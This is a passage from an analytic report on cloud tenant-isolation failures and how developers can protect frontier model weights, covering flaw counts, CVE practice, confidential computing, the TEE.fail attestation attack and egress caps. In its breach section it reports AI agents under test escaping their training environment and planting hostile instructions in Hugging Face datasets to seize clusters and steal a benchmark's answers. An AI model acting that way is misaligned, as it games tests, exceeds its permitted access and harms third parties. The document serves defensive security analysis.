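Keys are also easier to find and check than most data. The web server in VUSec's experiment always kept its private key in the same part of memory, between recognizable markers. The key was made from two prime numbers, and a wrong digit would almost certainly produce a number that was not prime, so the researchers could test whether they had read it correctly. Weights have no such simple test, so a thief would have to read each part several times to remove the errors.

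A slow leak is also useful only against secrets that remain valid until the attacker has extracted them. A web server's private key may stay in use for months, long enough for a 14-hour attack, but a temporary login token that expires after an hour would usually be worthless by the time the attacker found it.

### What a covert-channel speed leaves out

PAGE404's 8,500 bits per second is the speed at which a cooperating program can send data. The sender chooses a signal that the receiver can easily recognize, and both agree in advance on when each bit starts. An unwilling victim does neither, and its activity reveals only what happens to affect the shared hardware, which excludes most of its data.

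In the attack between separate GPUs, a cooperating sender could transmit any 20 bits it chose each second, but from a victim the attacker learned only roughly how long an answer was or whether the model had refused. A refusal reveals at most one bit per request, and collecting such bits would never reveal the model's weights. L1TF Reloaded and VMScape, by contrast, read memory directly, so their speeds do show how fast an attacker can take a victim's data.

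A covert channel is useful mainly to someone who already has a program that can read the data but cannot send it out. For example, a malicious library inside a developer's training environment could normally send a stolen key over the internet. If the developer has blocked outgoing connections, the library could still pass the key to a neighbouring tenant through shared hardware. The transfer would take a fraction of a second at PAGE404's speed and would not appear in the developer's network logs.

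## How often the boundary fails and whether attackers have used it

Security researchers found nearly all the known cross-tenant flaws, so the public record partly reflects where they chose to look. No official body counts these flaws. The nearest substitute is Wiz's *Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database*, a public list that grew out of an earlier collection by the security engineer Scott Piper. Anyone can propose an entry, and the maintainers review proposals.

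### Counting the known flaws

cirriustech's *How CSPs are failing at shared responsibility*, a blog post, counts the database's entries up to August 2023 for the three largest providers.

| Provider | All entries | High or critical severity | Entries that mention cross-tenant access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 66 | 13 | 3 |
| Azure | 46 | 21 | 9 |
| Google Cloud | 23 | 4 | 2 |

About one entry in ten mentions access to another customer's data, and most of those entries concern Azure. The blogger made this rough count in a couple of hours, and the entries vary greatly in importance. One AWS entry, for example, is a complaint about how the company changes its ready-made access policies.

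The count also ends before the actor-token flaw in Entra ID, CosmosEscape and the nine flaws in Looker Studio, and it leaves out AI hosting platforms. Adding those flaws and the published ones in Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core and Dify brings the total to more than 30. This is a minimum because it includes only flaws that someone found and made public.

No comparable count by layer exists, but senyuuri's *Cross-Tenant Isolation & Provider-Side Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of an online guide, sorts well-known cases by the boundary whose failure exposed other customers. It puts ChaosDB under accounts and Azurescape under identity, even though both attacks began in a container. Its three most detailed examples also fall under accounts or identity. senyuuri chose them for teaching, so they are not a representative sample. They do fit the pattern at AI platforms, where researchers usually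 reached other customers through credentials or missing checks and seldom by breaking out of a virtual machine.

One of these examples, AttachMe, would have been especially dangerous for a model's owner. Oracle's cloud keeps virtual disks separate from the machines that use them. The service that connects the two checked whether a customer had permission to attach disks, but not whether the disk belonged to that customer. Anyone who knew a disk's identifier could attach the disk to their own machine and read or change its contents, as long as it was detached or set up for sharing. These identifiers often appeared in public code. An attacker could have copied unencrypted weights from such a disk at full speed, without stealing a key or breaking out of their own virtual machine. Oracle fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

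Another flaw, from 2025, affected the connections that Azure customers set up between automated workflows and services such as databases and password stores. All customers' connections ran on one shared system, and Azure's management software held a token that worked on all of them. A crafted request could make the software use that token on another customer's connection. The flaw combined a platform-wide credential with a confused deputy. According to senyuuri, Microsoft's fix blocked the pattern in the crafted request but left the shared design in place.

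### Why Azure leads the list

Azure's lead goes back to at least 2022, when Protocol's *6 'nightmare' cloud security flaws were found in Azure* reported that most of the previous year's cloud flaws, and the worst of them, were Microsoft's. This may be partly because researchers return to products where they have already had success, as Wiz did with Cosmos DB.

Money also influences where researchers look. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, while Nanos and colleagues criticize AWS and Oracle for being stingy. The Atlantic Council reports that Google's cloud programme paid out about $3.6 million in a year. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports. If a neocloud has no published flaws, that may be because nobody has examined it. SemiAnalysis's tests in 2026 found serious faults at several neoclouds.

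Still, these biases probably don't explain the whole difference. Google also pays large bounties, yet had only two cross-tenant entries by August 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which was not seeking bounties, found that other large providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Azure's isolation was probably weaker than its rivals' in those years, but the ratio of nine to three to two is too crude to show by how much.

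### CVE numbers for cloud services

CVE numbers help users check whether they need to install a fix, so they are poorly suited to cloud services, where the provider can often repair a flaw for everyone at once. For years providers rarely issued CVE numbers for cloud flaws and told affected customers by email, if at all. Wiz's *Security industry call to action* argued that private emails made it very hard to track whether anyone had dealt with a problem. If the provider's own staff found and fixed a flaw, the public might never hear about it.

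In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* announced that the company would start assigning CVE numbers to flaws in its cloud services, and Google made a similar announcement later that year. New rules for the organizations that assign these numbers, also in 2024, called for an entry whenever a flaw could do significant harm, even if customers had nothing to install.

The resulting notices are short. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities* (2025) covers a batch of cloud flaws. Microsoft said of each that it had already fixed the problem and users did not need to act. GCVE's *CVE-2025-49707* (2025) reproduces an entry labeled "Exclusively Hosted Service". The entry describes faulty access control in Azure's virtual machines that let an authorized attacker "perform spoofing locally". This description doesn't make clear whether other tenants were at risk.

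Cross-tenant flaws are therefore hard to count from the new entries. *Azure*, a running tally by the security company STAR Labs, had reached 512 CVEs by June 2026, 98 of them critical, but it includes every kind of Azure flaw.

The Atlantic Council finds the new practice inadequate. Microsoft and Google promised CVE numbers only for critical flaws, and each company decides what is critical. CosmosEscape, for example, has no CVE entry, although Wiz called it critical.

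A cloud flaw without a CVE number cannot go into CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. If someone exploits such a flaw, the agency lacks its usual way of warning the public.

The brief also identifies gaps in who collects the information. Each provider runs its own reward programme and has no duty to publish the results. When a researcher finds a design fault in one cloud, no organization systematically checks whether the others have it too. The US government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025, so no public body now does the kind of investigation that exposed Microsoft's failures in 2023. The brief recommends restoring the Board with the power to demand evidence, and creating a government-backed system for sharing data on cloud flaws. Wiz's database cannot fill these gaps because Wiz cannot make providers contribute.

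### What "no evidence of exploitation" is worth

After most disclosures, the provider says it found no sign that anyone except the researchers had exploited the flaw. The value of this statement depends on how likely the provider's logs were to reveal an attack. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone had exploited a flaw. If the logs would reveal nine out of ten such attacks, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would reveal only half, it falls to about 5%. If the service never logged the relevant action, the chance stays at 10%.

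Providers rarely publish enough to tell which of these cases applies. Microsoft cited "extensive reviews of access logs" in its statement to Wiz on CosmosEscape, and internal records for the actor tokens, but described neither in any detail.

The period matters because some flaws stay open for years. According to the database's dates, as reproduced by cirriustech, the Azure flaw NotLegit was open from September 2017 to December 2021, and a flaw in an AWS login tool for Kubernetes was open from October 2017 to June 2022. Ruling out earlier attacks on either flaw would require more than four years of detailed logs. The database gives no dates for most of the more serious entries.

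Usually only the provider can search for evidence that attackers have used a flaw. senyuuri points out that many attacks on a provider's own systems leave traces only in the attacker's account, or nowhere. After the actor-token flaw, the maintainers of a severity score that Wiz's database uses added a question about whether the provider's logs can identify every customer who might have been affected, as labyrinthinesecurity explains in *Piercing index update (PI 1.6.1)*. The default answer is yes, so a flaw that nobody has reassessed is scored as if the logs can identify all of those customers.

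Databases that record whether attackers have used a flaw have similar weaknesses. The cirriustech list shows no known exploitation for any of its serious entries, including OMIGOD, which botnets were attacking within days of its announcement. STAR Labs lists 512 flaws for Azure and marks none as exploited. In the Storm-0558 attack, a customer noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

Attackers may well have missed most of the flaws that researchers found, especially those open only briefly, and none of this suggests that providers are lying. But when a flaw was open for years in a service with poor logs, "no evidence of exploitation" is only weak evidence that attackers didn't use it.

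### How real attackers get in

Attackers usually have easier ways into a company's cloud account than breaking the provider's isolation. Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* (2026) found that most publicly documented intrusions in 2025 began with software vulnerabilities, exposed passwords and keys, or misconfigurations. According to TechRadar's *'The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting'*, Google attributes 44.5% of cloud breaches in the second half of 2025 to software flaws, mainly in third-party products. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives the same figure for the first half of 2026, so one of the two reports may have the period wrong. The figure does not measure failures in the providers' isolation.

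Until 2026, the main real attacks related to cross-tenant flaws were those that exploited OMIGOD and those by Storm-0558. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face published a first account in mid-July and a detailed one on 27 July, which Nanos and colleagues summarize. From 9 July the agents uploaded datasets containing hostile instructions to Hugging Face, which processes datasets automatically on shared machines in Kubernetes. The instructions made the machines reveal credentials and then run the agents' code. By 11 July the agents had administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters. Nanos and colleagues don't explain how the agents moved between clusters, but they note that Hugging Face had no rule to reject containers configured to run with dangerous privileges. Hugging Face detected and contained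 the attack on 13 July.

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. It said they had been trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had taken them from Hugging Face's production database.

This was a cross-tenant flaw in the strict sense because Hugging Face ran the machines, an ordinary upload was enough to take control of them, and other customers could not have prevented it. Administrator rights over shared clusters normally extend to other customers' data, although the summary mentions only the theft of the test answers. Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had closed a similar route found by Wiz, but two years later hostile input got in through another feature.

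### The October 2026 breaches at AI developer platforms

In October a wave of attacks hit companies that host AI models or run developers' applications. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine that disclosed incidents that month, including Fireworks AI, Lightning AI, Zeabur and Railway. By 3 November the list included three more, among them NVIDIA's Brev, where the intruder may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines.

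The attackers mainly wanted the credentials for other services that customers store on these platforms, especially keys to AI models. These keys are easy to sell, and companies can use them to train a model on a competitor's answers, which is called distillation. Two of the victims, OpenCode and CommandCode, blamed their breaches on distillation attempts. Three victims reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents.

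Read and McCarthy could trace what happened to two business customers' keys after one of the breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tried each key with a single request. A program then checked whether the keys still worked, at most a few times an hour. In one case, heavy use began four days later, and the thief made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours to Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, about 90% of which succeeded.

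Wiz had shown the same danger at SAP AI Core in 2024, but only in a test with its own keys. In this case, thieves used a real customer's key. A stored key that let them download model weights would have been just as useful to them.

Fireworks, Lightning and Zeabur attribute their breaches to stolen credentials. Railway believes, based on preliminary findings, that its attackers instead gained extra privileges in the system that builds customers' applications. The table sorts the real attacks by cause.

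| Attack | Reported cause | Did it cross between tenants? | Was there a cross-tenant flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMIGOD, 2021 | Missing password check in Microsoft's agent | No, attackers broke into machines one at a time | Yes, where an Azure service had opened the agent to the network |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Stolen signing key, which Microsoft's software wrongly accepted | Yes, 22 organizations | Partly, because the attack also needed a theft |
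| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hostile dataset ran on shared machines | Yes, into clusters that served many customers | Yes |
| Fireworks, Lightning and Zeabur, October 2026 | Stolen credentials | Probably, since the attackers sought customers' stored keys | None reported |
| Railway, October 2026 | Extra privileges gained in the build system | Probably, as users report stolen cryptocurrency keys | Possibly, if the attackers began as ordinary customers |
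| OpenCode, October 2026 | An old system, not described further | Yes, customers' keys were abused | Unclear |
| Warp, October 2026 | A supplier's software or service | Unclear | None reported |

Several of these causes are provisional, because most of the companies were still investigating when Read and McCarthy wrote. Wiz also sells protection against such attacks. But the distinction between a flaw and a theft matters less to customers than to researchers. If a platform's staff or systems hold credentials that open many customers' secrets, stealing one gives an attacker the same access as finding a cross-tenant flaw. A breach can also force a platform to close, as Zeabur's is doing.

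### Is AI speeding up discovery?

Wiz says an early version of Atlas, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities, helped with its work on CosmosEscape, but does not say which steps Atlas contributed or how much time it saved. Some of the same researchers had found ChaosDB without Atlas, so they might have found this flaw without it too.

Nanos and colleagues mostly did not find the surge in published flaws that they expected AI to have caused. They saw no clear rise in the number of new CVEs per quarter for Kubernetes, Docker, the AI library PyTorch, or NVIDIA's GPU driver and CUDA. The Linux kernel had a record number of new CVEs in August 2026 but an average number in June.

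Nanos and colleagues found two exceptions. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models to find flaws, published significantly more flaws than comparable organizations. However, members may want to advertise their results, and the researchers ran so many tests that some results would look significant by chance. The number of CVEs in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software also rose, which the researchers attribute mainly to faster development and heavier use.

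Datadog reports a much larger change. The median application among its customers had 4 serious known vulnerabilities in February 2026 and 16 in November. Datadog attributes the increase to AI models that are good at finding flaws. The two results are compatible because Datadog counts unrepaired flaws in the software libraries that applications use. A single new flaw in a popular library can count in thousands of applications, and slow repairs raise the number further. Datadog's data also extends almost three months past SemiAnalysis's article. Datadog sells tools for finding such flaws.

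Neither source measures how fast people are finding cross-tenant flaws. CosmosEscape would be missing from both counts because it has no CVE number and was in Microsoft's own service. Nanos and colleagues add that AI may be making CVE counts less useful in general, since reviewers are overwhelmed and several people may find the same flaw before anyone publishes it.

Individual cases are better evidence that AI can find new flaws. The Atlantic Council cites 20 vulnerabilities that a Google AI agent found in open-source software and 22 that Mozilla and Anthropic found in the Firefox browser. Before they reached Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were trying to get out of their training environment and found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a widely used store for software packages.

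AI has more clearly made it easier to exploit flaws that are already public. SemiAnalysis's testers used AI models and published vulnerabilities to build a cross-tenant attack in an afternoon. Providers that take months to install fixes are the most exposed. People probably use AI to search for flaws in open-source components such as Kubernetes and NVIDIA's toolkit more than in a provider's private software, because anyone can give the open-source code to a model. The CosmosEscape researchers had to work through Cosmos DB's public query interface instead, and it is still unclear how much AI helps with that.

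## Protections that do not rest on the account boundary

A customer cannot repair its provider's software, but it can add protections that keep working if the separation between accounts fails, though each still requires trusting somebody. It can refuse to share servers, choose a hypervisor with strong evidence of its security, control its own encryption keys, run its models where the host cannot read them, and limit how fast data can leave its machines.

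### Dedicated hosts and bare metal

A dedicated host is a physical server on which the provider's hypervisor runs only one customer's virtual machines. A bare-metal server has no provider hypervisor, and the customer controls its operating system. Neither runs other customers' programs, which rules out escapes from a neighbour's container and side-channel attacks such as L1TF Reloaded.

The customer must trust the provider to keep everyone else off the server, and must also trust the provider's control plane, storage, network and staff. Model weights in a storage bucket are equally exposed whether or not the machines that read them are shared.

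Bare metal is not clearly safer than a dedicated host. The hypervisor on a dedicated host keeps tenants away from the hardware, which makes it hard for an earlier tenant to alter the firmware as Eclypsium did on bare metal at IBM. On bare metal, the provider has to clean the firmware between tenants and enforce its network rules outside the server.

### A hypervisor with a mathematical proof

On shared servers, much of the isolation between tenants depends on the quality of the hypervisor. AWS launched its Nitro system in 2017, moving storage, networking and much of the virtualization work onto separate hardware so that only a small hypervisor remained on the main processor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a newer component that AWS now runs on all machines with its Graviton5 processor. AWS has used formal verification on this component. This method proves mathematically that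 code behaves as specified for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only a sample.

The Isolation Engine sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The other parts of the hypervisor have to go through it, so a bug in them should not expose a customer's memory. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine's models and proofs total about 260,000 lines, all checked by a computer.

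The confidentiality proof compares two versions of a system that differ only in one virtual machine's private data. An observer outside that machine must see the same thing in both versions, whatever operations follow, except for information the machine is allowed to release. The integrity proof shows that an operation on one virtual machine leaves every other machine's private data unchanged.

These results are strong but cover a limited piece of software. Saidi announced that the verification covers the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that AWS will extend it, although Mulligan had earlier written that AWS had proved the engine correct for all its operations. The proofs also assume that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. L1TF was a hardware fault, so a proof of this kind would not have ruled it out. *What the Proofs Assume*, about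 seL4, an older verified kernel that inspired AWS's work, similarly lists side channels among the assumptions behind seL4's confidentiality proof.

A customer must trust AWS to run the code it verified, and must also trust the makers of the hardware. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would let them check the mathematics but not which version is running on a given server. The proof does not cover storage. Saidi's announcement is about Graviton5 machines and does not mention GPU machines, so the proof may not cover the servers that run a developer's models.

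### Who holds the encryption keys

Cloud services usually encrypt a large file with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key that stays in a separate key service. To read the file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which returns it decrypted, so the protection depends on who controls the master key.

If the provider holds it, the provider's software decides who may use it, which guards against little more than a stolen disk.

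A customer-managed master key is still stored in the provider's key service, but the customer writes the rules for its use and can disable it. An attacker who can open a storage bucket but is not allowed to use the key gets only unreadable data. The customer can also get a log of each use of the key. But the provider's software enforces the rules and writes the log, so the customer must trust the key service and every other service that is allowed to call it.

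A customer can also keep the master key outside the cloud. In one arrangement, the provider's storage service sends its key requests to a server that the customer runs elsewhere. The customer can refuse a request or disconnect the server, and keeps a log that an intruder at the provider cannot alter. But once the key server approves a request, the provider's service has a usable data key and handles the readable file. Encrypting the weights before uploading them is safer because the storage service never gets a key. The customer then has to trust its own key server and staff, and cannot recover the file if it loses the key.

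None of this protects a model while it is running, because whoever controls the host can normally read the machine's memory.

### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing protects a running virtual machine from its host. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this technology separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. A developer renting from a cloud no longer has to trust the cloud's hypervisor with its model weights, but it has to trust Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU.

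According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's version assumes an attacker who can control the host's operating system, hypervisor and BMC, install different firmware on the GPU, and move GPUs between virtual machines. This covers most of what an attacker could do after a container escape or a break-in to the provider's management network. The protection does not extend to attacks that take the chip apart, and whoever controls the host can still shut the job down.

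A confidential job on a GPU goes through these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them and keeps the key on its own key server. It also records the measurements it expects, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software it intends to run.
2. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor never gets, and measures the software as it loads. A small security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on the GPU's firmware before running it.
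3. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys to encrypt the traffic between them. This is necessary because the connection between the two chips is outside the protection of either.
4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report, a signed list of measurements. The GPU proves its identity with a unique key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture.
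5. The developer's key server checks that the signatures are genuine and the measurements match. It can use outside services for this. Intel's service checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's. NVIDIA says that users can proceed only if the report is valid.
6. If everything matches, the key server releases the key. The report can include a public key that the virtual machine has just generated, which lets the server encrypt its reply for that machine alone.
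7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

NVIDIA published a design in March 2026 that releases the model's key only after attestation, according to *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026). The design also puts each Kubernetes pod in its own hardware-isolated virtual machine, so the host's operating system no longer has to be trusted.

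Descriptions of the last step differ. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues say that data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on it. Their account is more detailed and more plausible. If they are right, protecting the weights at that point depends on the GPU's access controls and the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip package.

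### What can still go wrong inside the protected machine

The confidential virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who compromises it can take the weights and reconfigure the GPU. Attestation shows which software started, but not whether it has bugs.

Outsiders also find it hard to check the GPU's side, because NVIDIA publishes few details and keeps most of the code closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to piece together how it works from patents, talks and intercepted messages. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the processors' side that required firmware updates.

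Some side channels remain. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by watching which parts of memory it uses. Intel says software inside the machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines. AMD's *TDXRay* says such techniques are already known and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Encryption keys are a likelier target than model weights. A model reads its weights in much the same order whatever their values, so the access pattern probably reveals little about them.

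### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without confidential mode on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if confidential computing appears to add little overhead, but they also published the unfavorable results.

| Job | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
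| Answering requests on one GPU, patched software | under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | about 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The calculations ran at almost full speed, and most of the delay came from communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, which adds up when producing one token takes many commands. In one test with 185 commands per step, a step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands.

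The standard software in the table was slow mainly because the GPU had to wait each time the processor copied a new token back. The patch moved that copying to a separate worker, so the GPU could continue.

The slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. Encryption reduced the speed of their connection by 10% to 18%, which matters most in training, where GPUs exchange data constantly. In inference, short answers are slowed proportionally more than long ones because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

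Loading a model is also much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second from processor to GPU, against 51.6 without it. At those speeds, loading a one-terabyte model split across eight GPUs would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay matters mainly when a server keeps switching models rather than leaving one loaded for days. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested such switching on a single H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, which completed 45–70% more work with confidential mode off.

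NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims 98% of normal performance, which is consistent with the better results for inference but not with those for training.

### Jobs that need more than one server

The first confidential GPUs were hard to use together. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could use only one at a time because their set-up did not support more. NVIDIA later added a mode for servers with eight GPUs of that generation, and the newer B200s encrypt the traffic among all eight.

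Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks RDMA between GPUs in different servers, which large training jobs depend on. The data must instead pass through both servers' CPUs, over the same slow encrypted path that delays loading. They did not measure the slowdown, but it could easily make confidential mode impractical for a training job on thousands of GPUs.

A new standard called TDISP should let GPUs and network cards join the protected area directly, but it was not yet available on the tested hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" for companies that build frontier models, and a third generation of confidential computing in its Rubin chips. Until someone publishes measurements across many servers, confidential computing is better proven for running a frontier model than for training one.

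### TEE.fail: breaking attestation for under $1,000

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys that sign its reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik announced an attack that extracts one of Intel's signing keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device they built, which sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000. They used second-hand parts, an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records electrical signals), tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

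The data they recorded was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, so the researchers could build a dictionary of these values. While Intel's software signed a report, it looked up numbers in a table, and its choice of numbers depended on the secret key. The researchers could work out the key piece by piece by matching their recordings against the dictionary. Besides physical access, they needed full control of the server's operating system to steer the relevant data onto the one memory channel they could observe.

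With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a report certifying any machine as a genuine, fully updated confidential one. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU jobs without protection. The developer's key server in the steps above would have accepted the forged report and released the key to the weights. On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine.

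In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel had taken the same position on two earlier attacks on older memory. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and the server in Asad and Grunseid's benchmark had a Xeon 6. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope and says it plans no mitigations.

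An ordinary tenant can't carry out this attack on a cloud's servers, but a technician in the data centre might be able to. An attacker could also buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to forge reports elsewhere, though they would still have to get the developer's key server to communicate with their machine. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a processor is in a secure location, or releasing secrets only to a list of specific processors. Both measures require some trust in the provider, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary, and the researchers say users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

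### Limits on how fast data can leave

Frontier weights are large and a model's answers are small, so a developer can limit the rate at which data leaves its machines to one that allows the answers but makes copying the weights very slow. In its busiest test in confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU server produced about 5,700 tokens per second, or 23 kilobytes per second at roughly four bytes of text per token. Copying one terabyte at that rate would take about 17 months. Even with a limit ten times higher, it would take seven weeks, which is long enough for somebody to notice.

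The cap has to apply to all the developer's servers together. Otherwise, a thief who controlled 100 of them could send a different part of the file from each and finish in five days at the lower rate. A cap also doesn't protect an encryption key, because the key fits in 32 bytes.

The customer must trust whoever runs the equipment that enforces the cap. If the provider's virtual network enforces it, an attacker who controls that network can lift the cap, much as control of the gateway in CosmosEscape made customers' network restrictions useless. A developer with its own cluster can put the cap on separate equipment that it manages. The cap suits machines that answer requests better than those used for training, which regularly send very large files to storage.

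### Which protections work against which flaws

The table shows how well each protection would prevent theft of model weights if the customer had set it up properly. "Verified hypervisor" assumes each customer has its own virtual machines. "Outside keys" means the customer encrypted the weights before uploading them. "Confidential computing" means the customer also released the key only after attestation.

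| Flaw | Dedicated host | Verified hypervisor | Provider's keys | Customer-managed keys | Outside keys | Confidential computing | Cap on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-wide credential for stored data | Open | Open | Open | Limits | Stops | Stops | Open |
| Flawed agent in the customer's machine | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Limits | Limits |
| Identity token accepted in the wrong account | Open | Open | Open | Open | Limits | Limits | Open |
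| Container escape | Limits | Limits | Open | Open | Limits | Stops | Open |
| Shared fabric or management system | Open | Open | Open | Open | Limits | Limits | Open |
| Hardware leak | Stops | Limits | Open | Open | Open | Limits | Open |

Customer-managed keys offer less protection than their name suggests. For the weights to be usable, the developer has to let the storage service use the master key on its behalf. An attacker whose stolen credential lets them act as the storage service can send the same request the real service would, and the key service will grant it. The key protects the weights only if the credential gives access to the files without permission to decrypt them. A forged identity token can be worse, because an attacker who passes as the developer's administrator can rewrite the rules for the key. The log may record this, but an attacker with a fast connection can copy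 a terabyte in 13 minutes, which may be before anyone responds.

Encryption keys held externally protect stored files, but not files that a machine has already decrypted, so they don't help against a flawed agent on that machine. They only limit the harm from an attacker posing as an administrator, who can't read the bucket but may be able to run commands on the machines.

Confidential computing does not automatically protect against a flaw in an agent such as OMI either, because the agent runs inside the protected machine. The developer can build a machine image without the agent and refuse to release the key to any other image. If the approved image includes the agent, the machine will pass attestation with the vulnerable program in it, and the key server will release the key. The key server also needs logins that don't rely on the provider's identity service, because otherwise someone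 with a forged token could change the list of approved machines.

Dedicated hosts protect only partly against container escapes, because an attacker who escapes on another host may find credentials for the whole cluster, as in Azurescape. A verified hypervisor has the same weakness. Confidential computing protects better against this attack, because even a cluster administrator can't read a protected machine's memory from outside. It protects less completely against attacks through a shared fabric or management system, since the developer may have to turn it off to train across many servers.

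A cap on outgoing data works mainly against an intruder inside the customer's own machines. It doesn't apply to a thief who uses a storage credential to download the weights directly from the provider, or to one who has broken into the host or the shared network and can send the weights out through their own account.

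## Whether account boundaries alone can protect frontier weights

A developer relies on the account boundary alone if it puts its model weights in a separate cloud account, writes correct access policies and otherwise accepts the provider's standard arrangements. The argument that this is not enough for a frontier model has five premises:

1. The account boundary consists largely of software that the provider runs for all its customers.
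2. Software of this kind has failed at leading providers.
3. Frontier weights attract attackers who are able to find such failures.
4. A developer can replace a leaked key but cannot recall a stolen model.
5. The customer often can neither prevent the failure nor see it.

If all five premises are true, a developer could make no mistakes and still permanently lose control of its model. There is at least one serious objection to each premise.

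### The boundary is shared software

The provider's software enforces the boundary between accounts, but that alone may not show that the boundary is too weak to protect frontier weights. All computer security depends on software, and a developer with its own servers still runs Linux and NVIDIA's drivers. A large provider also employs more security engineers than most of its customers could, and AWS has mathematically verified part of its hypervisor.

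Sharing infrastructure with other customers still adds risk, because anyone who opens an account can probe the provider's software from the inside, which is how researchers found ChaosDB and CosmosEscape. An outsider would have to break into a private data centre before trying anything similar.

A customer's other precautions also tend to depend on the same provider. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, recommends independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. By that standard, a separate account, a bucket policy and a firewall rule are closer to one layer than three, because someone who can pass as the account's administrator can change them all.

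### Which parts of the cloud have failed

Most published cross-tenant flaws were in managed services, such as notebooks and chart builders, or at smaller companies that host AI models. None of the best-known flaws gave attackers a general way to read other customers' files in AWS or Google Cloud object storage. A developer that used only storage, identity and virtual machines would have avoided most of the known flaws, which is the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about frontier weights from them.

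But isolation has failed in core services too. AttachMe affected virtual disks at Oracle, the actor-token flaw affected Microsoft's identity service, and L1TF Reloaded stole a key from a virtual machine on Google Cloud.

Core services can also depend on managed ones. Wiz points out that a flaw in Cosmos DB can spread to the Microsoft products that rely on it, such as Entra ID. A company that does not use Cosmos DB directly can therefore still depend on it whenever its staff log in through Entra ID. Wiz did not show that it could have broken into Entra ID this way.

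RAND lists ChaosDB and Storm-0558 among its real-world examples of attacks through a supplier, though the only known intruders in ChaosDB were researchers. The premise is therefore true of leading providers in general, but there is much less evidence for it in the case of a few core services at a provider with a good record.

### Who would try to steal a frontier model

RAND based its study partly on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. The study identified 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class that should stop it. The table shows the requirements that matter most to a cloud customer.

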